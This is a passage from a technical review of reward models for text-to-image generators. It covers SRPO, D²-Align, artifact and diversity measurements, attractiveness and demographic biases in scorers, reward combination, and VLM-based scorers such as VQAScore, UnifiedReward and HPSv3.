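Liang, Zhang and Yang do without groups, making only one image per prompt. They use a critic, as TDPO does, but theirs is a modified copy of the generator. With HPS v2.1 as the reward, their method reached 36.4 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, compared with 36.0 for GRPO and 22.5 for DDPO. The gap with GRPO was larger on Stable Diffusion 1.5, at 39.1 against 37.8. These are training rewards, so they show faster optimization but not necessarily better images. Liang and colleagues warn that a stronger training method exposes more of a reward's faults.

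### SRPO and prompt words that correct the score

In September 2025, Shen, Li and colleagues returned to reward gradients in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*. Their method, Semantic Relative Preference Optimization (SRPO), changes both which diffusion steps are trained and how the score is calculated.

ReFL's jump to a clean image is too inaccurate for training the early steps. SRPO starts with a finished image from the generator and adds noise that it keeps a record of. The generator then predicts a small part of that noise, and the recorded noise takes care of the rest:

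recovered image = (noisy image − Δσ × predicted noise − (σ − Δσ) × recorded noise) / α

Here α and σ are the amounts of image and noise in the mixture, and Δσ is the small part of the noise that the generator has to predict. If the prediction is right, the formula recovers the original image exactly. The scorer therefore gets a recognisable picture even when the noisy image is 95% noise, and the scorer's gradient can train the early steps. SRPO also gives late steps less weight. In a test with PickScore on 200 prompts, annotators found more oversaturated, overly smooth or poorly detailed images when training covered only the late steps.

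The second change is to the text vector. SRPO scores each image twice, once with words for a desired quality added to the prompt and once with words for an unwanted one, and subtracts:

corrected score = image vector · (text vector with desired words − text vector with unwanted words)

Anything that a glossy finish adds to both scores cancels out, as in TextNorm, the 2024 method that compares a prompt with incorrect alternatives. The team measures realism this way, by comparing prompts that begin "Realistic photo" with ones that begin "CG Render". DanceGRPO instead adds a CLIP reward, so that CLIP's bias toward underexposed images works against HPS v2.1's bias toward oversaturated ones.

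Shen and colleagues trained FLUX.1 Dev with several methods, all using HPS v2.1 as the reward. For each of 500 prompts, five trained annotators rated the images. The last three columns give the percentage of ratings that were "Excellent".

| FLUX.1 Dev | HPS v2.1 score | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.9 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| ReFL | 29.8 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| DRaFT-LV | 29.6 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 4.7 |
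| DanceGRPO | 29.7 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 3.7 |
| SRPO without the added words | 29.4 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| SRPO | 28.9 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 29.4 |

SRPO got more than five times as many "Excellent" overall ratings as the original generator and the same HPS v2.1 score. The other methods raised that score but got fewer "Excellent" overall ratings than the original. The version of SRPO without the added words also did worse than the original, so training the early steps was not enough by itself. SRPO took 5.3 GPU-hours, compared with 480 for DanceGRPO.

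The size of the improvement depends partly on the rating guidelines. Annotators had to mark images down for oily surfaces, oversaturated colours and overly simple textures, which are the faults SRPO targets. These runs also may not show the competing methods at their best. Those methods raised HPS v2.1 scores by less than one point here, compared with almost seven in DanceGRPO's own experiment on FLUX, and DanceGRPO ran without its CLIP reward.

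Because both versions of the prompt contain the user's request, the subtraction also cancels much of the reward for following it. ImageReward barely changed (from 1.115 to 1.118), and GenEval fell slightly, from 67.8% to 66.5%. TextNorm avoids this problem because its alternative prompts change the requested content.

SRPO's results also depend on how well the scorer has learned the added words. "Painting", the most common of the style words in HPS v2's training prompts, gave the best results. "Cyberpunk" was rarer and produced grid-like artifacts. When Shen and colleagues used plain CLIP as the scorer, realism improved only a little, while PickScore worked about as well as HPS v2.1. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced D²-Align in December. It learns a correction to the text vector, so nobody has to choose the words by hand.

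## Oversaturation, artifacts and lost diversity measured, 2025 to 2026

DanceGRPO, Pref-GRPO and SRPO relied mostly on visual inspection to assess oily surfaces, unnatural colours and repetitive images. From late 2025, researchers measured these faults separately, using labelled pairs of images, a diversity benchmark and matched sets of portraits.

### Colour and artifacts

Hong and colleagues fine-tuned Janus-Pro, which generates an image one token at a time, much as a language model generates text, rather than by diffusion. A fault that appears in both kinds of generator is more likely to come from the reward than from the denoising process.

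They trained separate copies with different rewards. One used the Human Preference Score (HPS). Another used Grounding DINO, an object detector, to check whether the requested objects were present. A third used a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge how well an image matches its prompt, and a fourth combined HPS with the detector.

Training on HPS raised the HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered the detector's score, and PickScore did not rise steadily. The images became more vivid and then oversaturated, and the scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Training on the detector or the prompt-matching model produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects, with lower aesthetic scores. All four copies made structural errors, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

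Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images to test whether existing scorers penalise artifacts. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, but only one contained artifacts. A tie counted as half a correct answer.

| Scorer | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Flawed image scored higher | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42 |
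| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80 |

With 202 pairs, the margin of error is about seven points, so HPS did no better than guessing. This is surprising, because the guidelines for HPD v2 told annotators to favour less distorted images. HPS may miss small local errors because it compresses the whole image into a single vector, while ImageReward's cross-attention works with separate patches. UnifiedReward's main problem was ties. When it gave the two images different scores, it scored the clean one higher 78% of the time.

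ArtifactReward is the team's own scorer. It asks a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and the score is the probability of "no" relative to "yes". The model's weights stay fixed, while an automatic procedure rewrites the question using examples the model got wrong and keeps the wordings that work best on about 200 labelled images. If any of those images also appear in the test pairs, the 80% figure is too high.

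Hong and colleagues also tested the trained generators on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require general knowledge. For example, a request for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival should produce mooncakes. GPT-4o grades the images, and the overall score is weighted 70% for consistency with the prompt, 20% for realism and 10% for aesthetics.

| Training reward | Realism, 1B model | Overall, 1B model | Realism, 7B model | Overall, 7B model |
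|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0.355 | 0.278 | 0.547 | 0.469 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.359 | 0.475 | 0.451 |
| HPS and detector | 0.481 | 0.379 | 0.570 | 0.516 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.380 | 0.661 | 0.488 |
| All three | 0.577 | 0.401 | 0.647 | 0.523 |

HPS training improved the small model even on realism, despite the saturated colours. It made the large model less realistic and slightly worse overall. DanceGRPO's GenEval results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX had a similar split. In both cases, the likely reason is that the weaker generator makes more mistakes that HPS can correct.

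The small model's gain may also depend on the benchmark. On LMM4LMM, which uses two fine-tuned models as judges, HPS training raised the small model's score for visual quality from 0.406 to 0.424 but barely changed its score for matching the prompt (0.506 to 0.507).

### Diversity

Chen and colleagues built DivGenBench to measure the loss of diversity. It has 3,200 prompts, with 800 for each of four kinds of variety:

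- **Identity:** portraits that vary in age, ethnicity, gender and facial features. The score is the average similarity between the faces, according to a face-recognition network, so lower is better.
- **Style:** scenes in 27 styles of painting. Each generated image is matched to the most similar painting in a large collection. The score estimates how much of the collection the generator's images would eventually match, relative to a sample of real paintings.
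- **Layout:** between two and five objects of one type. The score measures how little the objects' positions overlap across images made from the same prompt.
- **Tone:** scenes with a requested brightness, contrast or saturation. The score adds up how much each of these varies across the images.

Most of the prompts ask for a specific variation, so the benchmark partly measures whether a generator still follows instructions. For example, a generator that ignores "black and white" loses tonal variety. The layout score counts images with different numbers of objects as less similar, so a generator can appear more diverse simply because it makes inconsistent counting errors.

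Chen and colleagues trained FLUX.1 Dev with four methods. The HPS v2.1 column gives the average score on ordinary prompts.

| Method and reward | HPS v2.1 | Identity (lower is better) | Style | Layout | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO, HPS v2.1 | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPS v2.1 | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
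| SRPO, HPS v2.1 | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align, HPS v2.1 | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
| DanceGRPO, HPS v2.1 and CLIP | 0.333 | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPS v2.1 and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |

With HPS v2.1 as the only reward, Flow-GRPO reached the highest HPS v2.1 score but lost the most variety of every kind, and its style coverage fell by three-quarters. Twenty human evaluators also chose which of five generators best showed the requested variety and avoided repetition. For tone, they chose the original FLUX 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. The team's own method, D²-Align, came first with 33.7%.

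D²-Align changes the text vector that HPS v2.1 compares with the image. It first learns a vector b, which is the same for every prompt, and uses it as follows:

e₊ = text vector + b, rescaled to length 1

e₋ = text vector − b, rescaled to length 1

shifted text vector = e₋ + 1.5 × (e₊ − e₋)

In the first stage, the generator stays frozen while training adjusts b to maximise the shifted score of the generator's own images. In the second stage, b stays fixed and the generator trains on the shifted score.

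Chen and colleagues argue that this corrects the scorer's bias toward glossy images. They show that adding "realistic" to the prompt of a glossy image lowers its score, so a suitable change to the text vector can counteract the bias. But that doesn't show that the first stage finds such a change. If b is short, the rescaling has little effect and the shifted text vector is close to the original plus 2b. The score then becomes, apart from an overall scale,

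shifted score ≈ original score + 2 × (image vector · b)

The added term does not depend on the prompt. It gives a bonus to images whose vectors point in the direction of b. The first stage sets b to make this bonus large for FLUX's existing images, so b should point roughly toward the average of their vectors. The first stage uses no human judgements and does not compare glossy images with natural ones, so it cannot separate features people would consider faults from the rest. If FLUX's images are already glossy, the bonus can reward gloss too.

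More likely, b keeps the generator close to its original output, somewhat like a KL penalty. When Chen and colleagues added b to DanceGRPO, the HPS v2.1 score rose from 0.310 to only 0.319, compared with 0.361 without b. Identity variety returned to its original level, and variety in style, layout and tone rose above their original levels. Part of the benefit may therefore come from optimising HPS v2.1 less.

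That can't be the whole explanation, because D²-Align reached the same HPS v2.1 score as Flow-GRPO with the combined reward, but with much more variety in style, layout and tone. The two methods also differ in other ways, since D²-Align trained the generator for 20 steps using reward gradients and Flow-GRPO for 300 steps using policy gradients. Within D²-Align, though, the learned vector worked better than hand-picked words or no correction. Researchers could test the bias explanation directly by checking whether the shifted score predicts people's choices between glossy and natural images better than the original score does.

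### Deliberately plain or ugly images

Sometimes a user wants an image that most people would find unattractive, such as a blurred photograph or a painting with clashing colours. *Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether scorers favour images that follow such requests. A language model added undesirable qualities, such as poor lighting or missing detail, to 300 ordinary captions. Several generators then made one image from each original caption and one from each altered caption. The scorers received the altered caption and both images. The correct choice was the image that a large vision-language model rated as the better match for the altered caption. That model's ratings agreed well with people's.

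| Scorer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain BLIP | 96.5 |
| Plain CLIP | 91.3 |
| PickScore | 85.1 |
| First Human Preference Score | 83.5 |
| ImageReward | 76.2 |
| MPS | 70.6 |
| HPS v2.1 | 56.5 |

The plain models did best, so the altered captions were not too difficult for models of this kind. The clearest comparison is between BLIP and ImageReward, which is built on BLIP and scored 20 points lower. Comparing CLIP with PickScore and HPS v2.1 is less exact, because Guo and colleagues tested a smaller CLIP than the one those two are built on.

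The ranking of the scorers fits how their developers collected labels. PickScore and the first Human Preference Score were trained on users' choices for their own prompts, and HPS v2 on the choices of contractors told to put attractiveness ahead of prompt match. Guo and colleagues accept that the scorers do what they were trained to do, but argue that one general standard of beauty should not override an explicit request. If most users want attractive images, that justifies making them the default when a prompt leaves the matter open, but not when it asks for something else.

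The scorers showed a similar bias on faces. Guo and colleagues edited happy faces to look angry, fearful or sad and gave the scorers a prompt describing the negative emotion. ImageReward scored the angry face above the happy one only 55% of the time, and the fearful face 49% of the time. HPS v2 did so 70% and 64% of the time, and plain BLIP 96% and 79%.

This bias can carry over to generators. Guo and colleagues tested a version of FLUX that DanceGRPO had trained on HPS v2.1 and CLIP. Only about 36% of the images it made from altered captions fitted those captions better than its ordinary images did. They also asked it for faces with particular emotions and scored the results with BLIP. Compared with the original FLUX, the score for angry faces fell from 0.51 to 0.27, while the score for happy faces rose from 0.50 to 0.61.

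Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, trained on PickScore with Flow-GRPO, followed the altered captions about as often as the original model did. PickScore's better accuracy on such captions may explain this, but the generator and training method also differed.

### Attractive faces and demographic groups

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, first tested whether attractiveness biases human preference labels. They asked 47 participants to rank sets of four faces. Participants believed all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Between the real photographs, participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when asked to judge image quality. The effect was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference. Rewording the task might therefore reduce this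 bias in future datasets, but would not remove it.

To test scorers, Mannering and colleagues edited 100 photographs of celebrities. They changed 40 facial attributes one at a time by varying amounts, which produced 16,000 images, and scored each one with the prompt "a photo of a face". "Attractive" was the attribute that correlated most strongly with scores from HPS v2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64) and MPS (0.49). For ImageReward, its correlation was 0.30, and three other attributes correlated more strongly. "Attractive" was not among the five strongest attributes for plain CLIP, which suggests that the bias toward attractive faces comes mainly from preference training.

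The edits may not completely isolate attractiveness, because the label comes from the celebrity dataset, where it can overlap with other attributes such as youth. PickScore also correlated with "young" (0.56), and HPS v2.1 correlated negatively with "chubby" (−0.58).

The bias can make a weaker generator score higher than a stronger one. In one example, a portrait from Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, had visible flaws but showed an attractive face. GPT-Image-2, released in 2026, made a similar portrait of an unattractive person. PickScore, ImageReward, HPS v2.1 and MPS all scored the older generator's image higher. HPS v2.1 gave it 0.30 and the GPT-Image-2 portrait 0.26. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap would imply at least a 95% preference for the older image.

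In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied race and gender using ReNO, which adjusts an image's starting noise to raise its score. They first searched for starting noise that produced a person from a particular group when the prompt mentioned only an occupation, such as "a photo of a doctor". They then optimised that noise with different scorers and used a CLIP-based classifier to check how the person's apparent race had changed.

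Optimising HPS turned 89.2% of the non-White people in the images White, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for plain CLIP. White people almost always remained White. When the team lowered the scores instead of raising them, the images kept their original group more often, which suggests that the scorers caused much of the change. The starting noise was unusual, so any adjustment might also have pushed the images back toward the generator's typical output. The classifier may also have introduced errors, since it relies on CLIP and may share some of the scorers' biases.

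Scores for existing images showed the same pattern. In sets of portraits designed to differ mainly in race and gender, HPS and ImageReward generally scored White people highest and Asian people lowest. They did so even for negative prompts such as "dishonest", so the ranking does not simply reflect a link between White people and favourable descriptions. PickScore showed smaller racial differences. Many scorers also gave higher scores to whichever gender was more common in an occupation.

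Optimising for PickScore increased the share of images that a classifier labelled sexual by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The prompts described ordinary scenes, such as a woman holding a cellphone.

Unlike these experiments, a 2024 experiment at Pinterest fine-tuned a generator, and training with ImageReward made skin tones less balanced. Some of the bias may come from the preference labels. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) found gender and ethnicity biases in the human preference datasets, then tested reward models trained on those datasets. The test used FLUX images of people, generated from prompts that differed only in the ethnicity and gender named.

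### Why combining rewards helps only partly

The usual way to combine rewards is a weighted sum, which works best when one scorer penalises the faults that another misses. In the WISE results, adding the detector to HPS improved the large model's consistency with the prompt from 0.416 to 0.478, but the model's images still looked saturated. The detector checks for objects, not natural colour, and it gave both images the same score in 143 of the 202 artifact pairs. Adding ArtifactReward improved realism much more, because it penalises a fault that the other two rewards largely miss.

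The weights also give limited control over the result. Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on four rewards: plain CLIP, HPS, and two scorers from their earlier work, ICT and HP. ICT measures how fully an image contains what the prompt describes, and HP predicts human preference. The table shows how often the trained generator's image scored higher than the original model's.

| Training reward | CLIP (%) | HPS (%) | ICT (%) | HP (%) | All four at once (%) |
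|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS only | 37.1 | 88.3 | 50.1 | 41.7 | 8.0 |
| HP only | 44.3 | 57.3 | 52.5 | 90.3 | 13.7 |
| Equal weights | 47.4 | 83.0 | 51.1 | 52.1 | 12.7 |
| ICT and HP weighted four times as much | 44.1 | 79.9 | 52.0 | 57.2 | 12.4 |
| Ba and colleagues' method | 43.6 | 61.7 | 56.4 | 85.2 | 17.1 |

Training with equal weights gave much the same result as training on HPS alone. Even with only a tenth of the total weight, HPS improved far more often than the other scores. CLIP and ICT are hard to raise, since training on CLIP alone won only 53% of comparisons on CLIP score, and training on ICT alone won only 57% on ICT score. HP is easy to raise alone, but its scores span a narrow range. In one check on 50 images per prompt, they varied about a tenth as much as HPS scores, so HP had little influence on the sum. Rescaling the scores, as DanceGRPO does, addresses HP's narrow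 range but not the difficulty of raising CLIP and ICT.

Ba and colleagues offer another explanation. Some prompts allow higher scores than others, but training usually minimises a fixed target minus the weighted sum of scores. They argue that when the target is higher than a good image for that prompt can reach, the generator has to exploit the scorer to get closer to it. The argument fails for this loss because the target is a constant and doesn't affect the gradient, so training pushes every prompt's score upward without limit. It does apply to a loss with a threshold, like ReFL's, because a threshold that is right for one prompt may be too high for another. Their proof also assumes, without showing, that images get worse when their scores are pushed past the highest level an acceptable image can reach.

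Ba and colleagues' method still sensibly gives each prompt a target that the generator can reach. Before training, the generator makes 50 images per prompt, and they keep the scores of those on the Pareto frontier. An image is on the frontier if no other image scores at least as high on every measure and higher on at least one. Training moves the scores of new images toward this frontier, using optimal transport to pair new scores with frontier scores so that the total squared distance is smallest.

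Every 100 steps, GPT-4o also checks the images for each scorer's typical signs of overoptimization. It removed HPS at step 200 because of oversaturation and CLIP at step 600 because of pixelated textures, and training resumed from an earlier version each time. Only ICT and HP remained after that, so the final result doesn't balance all four rewards. The method then looked for new targets among the images made during training.

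Ten annotators preferred this method to the original generator in 76.3% of comparisons and to a weighted mix of the four rewards in 79.6%, so the weighted mix may have been no better than the original. They preferred it to training on HP alone in only 61.3%, which suggests that much of the improvement may come from relying on HP instead of HPS.

Combining rewards does even less to guarantee diversity. A weighted sum of single-image scores still rates each image on its own, so Jena and colleagues' argument about collapse also applies to it. In the DivGenBench results, adding CLIP to HPS v2.1 restored the variety of faces for both DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, but their images still varied less than the original FLUX's in style, layout and tone.

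Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AR-GRPO*, found that variety fell with a broader mix of rewards. They trained LlamaGen, another autoregressive generator, on the sum of CLIP, HPS v2, an image-quality score and a vision-language model's rating of realism, with a KL penalty. In experiments where the generator received object categories instead of prompts, recall, the share of real images that resemble something the generator makes, fell by between 0.06 and 0.12 in all four model configurations. In the worst case it dropped from 0.46 to 0.34, while precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, rose from 0.81 to 0.88.

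## Reward models built on vision-language models, from 2025

CLIP-style scorers have two weaknesses that better fine-tuning methods cannot fix. Their developers trained them on images from generators that are now old, and CLIP compares the prompt with the image only after encoding each separately. A vision-language model (VLM) processes the words and the image together. HPSv3, released in August 2025, combined a VLM with a large new dataset. Its developers' experiments suggest that neither change would have achieved much without the other.

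### What CLIP-style scorers miss

The newest generator in HPD v2 was Stable Diffusion 2.0. Ma and colleagues point out that the dataset also lacked high-quality photographs to represent the top of the quality range.

The other weakness is that CLIP's text encoder treats a prompt much like an unordered bag of words, so it confuses "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse", according to Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*. They tested scorers on Winoground, where each item has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. To pass an item, a scorer must match each image to the right caption and each caption to the right image.

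| Scorer | Winoground items passed (%) |
|---|---|
| Random scores | 16.7 |
| Plain CLIP | 7.8 |
| PickScore | 6.8 |
| HPS v2 | 4.0 |
| ImageReward | 12.8 |
| VQAScore | 46.0 |
| People | 85.5 |

The preference models did worse than random scoring. A scorer fails an item if it rates the same image higher for both captions, and preference training encourages this by rewarding attractive images regardless of the prompt. ImageReward also failed, although its cross-attention lets words and image patches interact, so mixing text and image early is not enough to prevent the failure.

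Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling*, found the same weakness on 365 pairs of images in which one image broke some of the spatial relations in the prompt. PickScore chose the correct image 50.9% of the time, ImageReward 47.9% and HPS v2.1 46.3%, all close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Reading a score from the word "yes"

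A VLM turns patches of the image into vectors and passes them, along with vectors for the words, through the layers of a language model. The model outputs a probability for each possible next word. Researchers can get a reward from the model by reading the probability of one answer, having the model write a judgement, or replacing its output layer with a small network that returns a number.

VQAScore, which Lin and colleagues introduced in April 2024, uses the first method:

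VQAScore = P("Yes", given the image and the question)

The question is "Does this figure show '[prompt]'? Please answer yes or no." The probability of "yes" is more informative than the answer. LLaVA-1.5, a VLM, answered "yes" to 80% of a set of questions whose correct answer was "no", but its probability of "yes" can still be lower when the image matches the prompt less well. The probability also changes smoothly with the pixels, so a generator could train on its gradient.

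Lin and colleagues used existing vision-language models (VLMs) and trained their own, which has a language model of 11 billion parameters. In most VLMs the image comes before the question, so the image vectors can't depend on the question. In their model, the image and question vectors can depend on each other. It passed 46.0% of Winoground items, compared with 29.8% for LLaVA-1.5, which has a larger language model. Neither model was trained on human preferences between images.

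VQAScore also gave the preferred image the higher score in 84 of 100 Pick-a-Pic pairs, compared with 76 for plain CLIP and 70 for PickScore. PickScore was trained on this kind of data, so its low result probably reflects how Lin and colleagues selected the pairs, which they filtered by hand to remove noisy labels and explicit content.

VQAScore doesn't measure aesthetics, as its developers acknowledge. On the HPD v2 test set, where annotators put attractiveness first, it scored 69.7%, compared with 83.3% for HPS v2. It remains useful for measuring how well an image matches its prompt, and *DEPICT* (October 2026) uses its question for one part of a larger score.

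### Written judgements

In *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained a VLM, UnifiedReward, to output text that gives either a score for one image or a sentence identifying the better of two images. They used the ordinary language-model loss, which raises the probability of the words in the correct answer, instead of the Bradley–Terry loss. Only about 69,000 of the 236,000 training examples concerned generated images. The rest concerned generated videos or answers to questions about existing images and videos.

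They tested it on GenAI-Bench, a set of human comparisons between generated images. These figures leave out ties:

| Scorer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.0 |
| PickScore | 67.2 |
| HPS v2 | 68.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B, untrained | 53.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B, image-generation data only | 64.0 |
| UnifiedReward on LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 70.9 |
| UnifiedReward on Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 68.9 |
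| UnifiedReward on Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 76.0 |
| UnifiedReward on Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 79.0 |

The untrained VLM was barely better than guessing, and training it only on judgements of generated images left it below all three older scorers. Longer training on the same data added one point. Most of the remaining improvement came from the other tasks, which suggests that this VLM needed more training in evaluating images in general. The choice of VLM also mattered, as two 7-billion-parameter models differed by five points.

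A written score usually takes one of a few values, which produces ties. UnifiedReward tied on 92 of the 202 artifact pairs in the test by Hong and colleagues. A later version, UnifiedReward-Think, writes a long chain of reasoning before its verdict. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that learning to do this also improved the model's answers when it gives them without written reasoning.

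### Checklists

*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from the group behind ImageReward, breaks the judgement into 61 yes/no questions. Annotators answered these questions for 48,000 images, which gave 3 million answers, and the team fine-tuned a VLM to reproduce them. The final score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × answer₁ + w₂ × answer₂ + … + w₆₁ × answer₆₁

The score is a weighted sum of the answers, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0, so anyone can see which answers made one image score higher than another. The team fitted the weights to 44,000 human preference pairs by logistic regression, which amounts to the Bradley–Terry model with this sum as the score. Only one question concerns the match with the prompt, compared with 25 on fidelity, 14 on quality and 13 on composition.

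VisionReward was slightly less accurate than HPS v2 on the HPD v2 test set, at 81.7% compared with 83.3%. On the team's own 500 pairs, VisionReward reached 59.5% without ties and PickScore reached 57.6%, a difference well within the margin of error.

Other checklists use questions tailored to each prompt. Lin and colleagues had found in 2024 that such methods often produced nonsensical questions. For a prompt about someone talking happily on the phone while another person sits angrily, one method produced "is the someone happy?" When these methods used the same VLM as VQAScore, they passed 9.8% to 16.0% of Winoground items, while VQAScore passed 46.0%.

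By June 2026 the approach worked well enough to serve as a training reward. In *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Pro writes the questions and records which ones depend on others. If the image has no dog, for example, a question about the dog's colour automatically counts as failed. Qwen3.5-27B, the VLM that answers the questions, gave the same answer as a human annotator on 91.9% of 1,810 questions.

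### HPSv3's data

HPSv3 uses a trained scoring network, like most earlier scorers, but puts it on top of a VLM. Its dataset, HPDv3, has 1.17 million comparisons covering 1.08 million images. About 30% of the images come from HPD v2 and another 31% from Midjourney, a commercial generator whose users had picked their favourite of four images. Most of the rest come from 15 other generators, including FLUX.1 Dev, Stable Diffusion 3 and Infinity. The dataset also includes 57,759 high-quality photographs. VLMs captioned these, and generators made competing images from the captions.

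Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair, except the Midjourney pairs. To qualify, annotators had to agree with a panel of 20 professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Ma and colleagues told annotators to weigh detail, artistry and aesthetics, and not to judge only by how well the image matched the text. For training, the team kept only pairs whose labels had a confidence of at least 95%. This confidence differs from the share of votes, since one published example has a confidence of 0.98 with eight of nine annotators in agreement.

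Ma and colleagues chose the photographs with an aesthetic predictor. They found that LAION's original predictor strongly preferred oil paintings, so they retrained a model with a similar design on 20,000 newly labelled images. They then discarded photographs scoring below 4 and kept the highest-scoring ones in each of 12 subject categories. HPSv3 therefore didn't directly inherit the preferences of LAION's predictor, but a single aesthetic score that ignored the prompt still determined which photographs would represent the best quality.

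HPSv3's training data also included 350,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, 120,000 from ImageReward's dataset and 250,000 from HPD v2, bringing the total to 1.52 million pairs. A separate model of the same design selected the HPD v2 pairs. Good results on the test sets of these three datasets therefore don't show that HPSv3 generalises to unfamiliar kinds of data.

### Scores as distributions

The VLM is Qwen2-VL, with 7 billion parameters. A small network reads its output and produces two numbers for each image, a mean μ and a standard deviation d. HPSv3 treats the score as a draw from a Gaussian distribution with that mean and spread. The predicted preference is the Bradley–Terry probability averaged over all possible draws:

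P(A preferred to B) = average of σ(s_A − s_B), with s_A from N(μ_A, d_A²) and s_B from N(μ_B, d_B²)

If the means differ by 2 with no spread, the prediction is 88%, as in the ordinary model. If both standard deviations are 2, it falls to about 73%. A label that contradicts the prediction then gives a loss of 1.3 instead of 2.1, so an annotator's mistake changes the model less. But when the label agrees with the prediction, the loss is higher, at 0.32 instead of 0.13. A large spread therefore lowers the loss only on pairs whose labels are hard to predict.

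HPSv3 always gives the image with the higher mean score a greater than 50% predicted chance of being preferred, whatever the spread. The new loss can therefore improve accuracy only by helping the model learn better mean scores.

### Accuracy

On the HPDv3 test set, HPSv3 scored the preferred image higher 76.9% of the time, compared with 65.6% for PickScore, 65.3% for HPS v2 and 48.6% for plain CLIP. On the HPD v2 test set, its accuracy was 85.4%, about the rate at which a single annotator agrees with the average ranking. On ImageReward's test set, its accuracy was 66.8%, slightly below the 67.5% for MPS, the 2024 scorer that adds cross-attention to CLIP.

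HPSv3's result on Pick-a-Pic is in doubt. Ma and colleagues report 72.8%, ahead of PickScore's 70.5%. But when Yang, Ma and colleagues ran the released HPSv3 with the official Pick-a-Pic procedure for *DiT-Reward* (2026), they got 65.1%. Different treatment of ties might explain the gap. Under the official procedure, the older and much smaller PickScore still better predicts what Pick-a-Pic's users chose.

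HPSv3 may also be poor at ranking images from a single recent generator. It scored about 74% on the Qwen-Image pairs in the dataset from *HPSv3++*. But the dataset's developers had removed every pair on which HPSv3 and another VLM both contradicted the human label. This cut the aesthetic pairs from 164,000 to 117,000 and the prompt-match pairs from 145,000 to 95,000. If the test pairs are typical and the removed pairs count as errors, HPSv3's accuracy would have been about 53% for aesthetics and 48% for prompt match. Some of the removed labels were surely mistakes, but the 74% figure is clearly too favourable.

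### Size, architecture and data

Ma and colleagues trained several models on HPSv3's data with the same settings:

| Model | ImageReward (%) | Pick-a-Pic (%) | HPD v2 (%) | HPDv3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-H | 62.4 | 63.9 | 82.3 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 2 billion parameters | 57.9 | 63.6 | 80.8 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion, ordinary loss | 66.1 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion, Gaussian scores | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

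Model size mattered far more than either the change of architecture or the new loss. Moving from the small VLM to the large one added about ten points on HPDv3, while the Gaussian scores added 0.6. The small VLM beat CLIP-H by 2.8 points on HPDv3 but did worse on the other three test sets, including by 4.5 points on ImageReward's, even though it has about twice as many parameters.

The CLIP result of 63.5% may be too low. PickScore and HPS v2 both score higher on HPDv3 without using any of its training data, so the shared settings probably didn't suit CLIP. Better settings might recover a few points, but probably not the 13 that separate it from the large VLM. The experiment also doesn't include a CLIP with 7 billion parameters, which it would need to fully separate the effect of size from that of architecture.

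Yang and colleagues also found that a larger model was more accurate when they turned the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 into a reward model. They added a small scoring network to its internal layers and trained the model on the same mixture of data as HPSv3. The version with 2.5 billion parameters reached 71.5% on HPDv3 and 57.9% on ImageReward's test set, while the version with 8.1 billion reached 77.6% and 67.0%, slightly above HPSv3 on both. A large model with no language-model backbone can therefore do as well as a VLM. Using a newer VLM doesn't necessarily help much. *HPSv3++* reports that replacing Qwen2-VL with the newer Qwen3-VL raised accuracy on HPDv3 only from 76.9% to 77.6%.

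Another experiment by Ma and colleagues shows that model size alone is not sufficient. They trained the large VLM on each of the older datasets separately, so each resulting model can be compared with the scorer originally trained on the same dataset.

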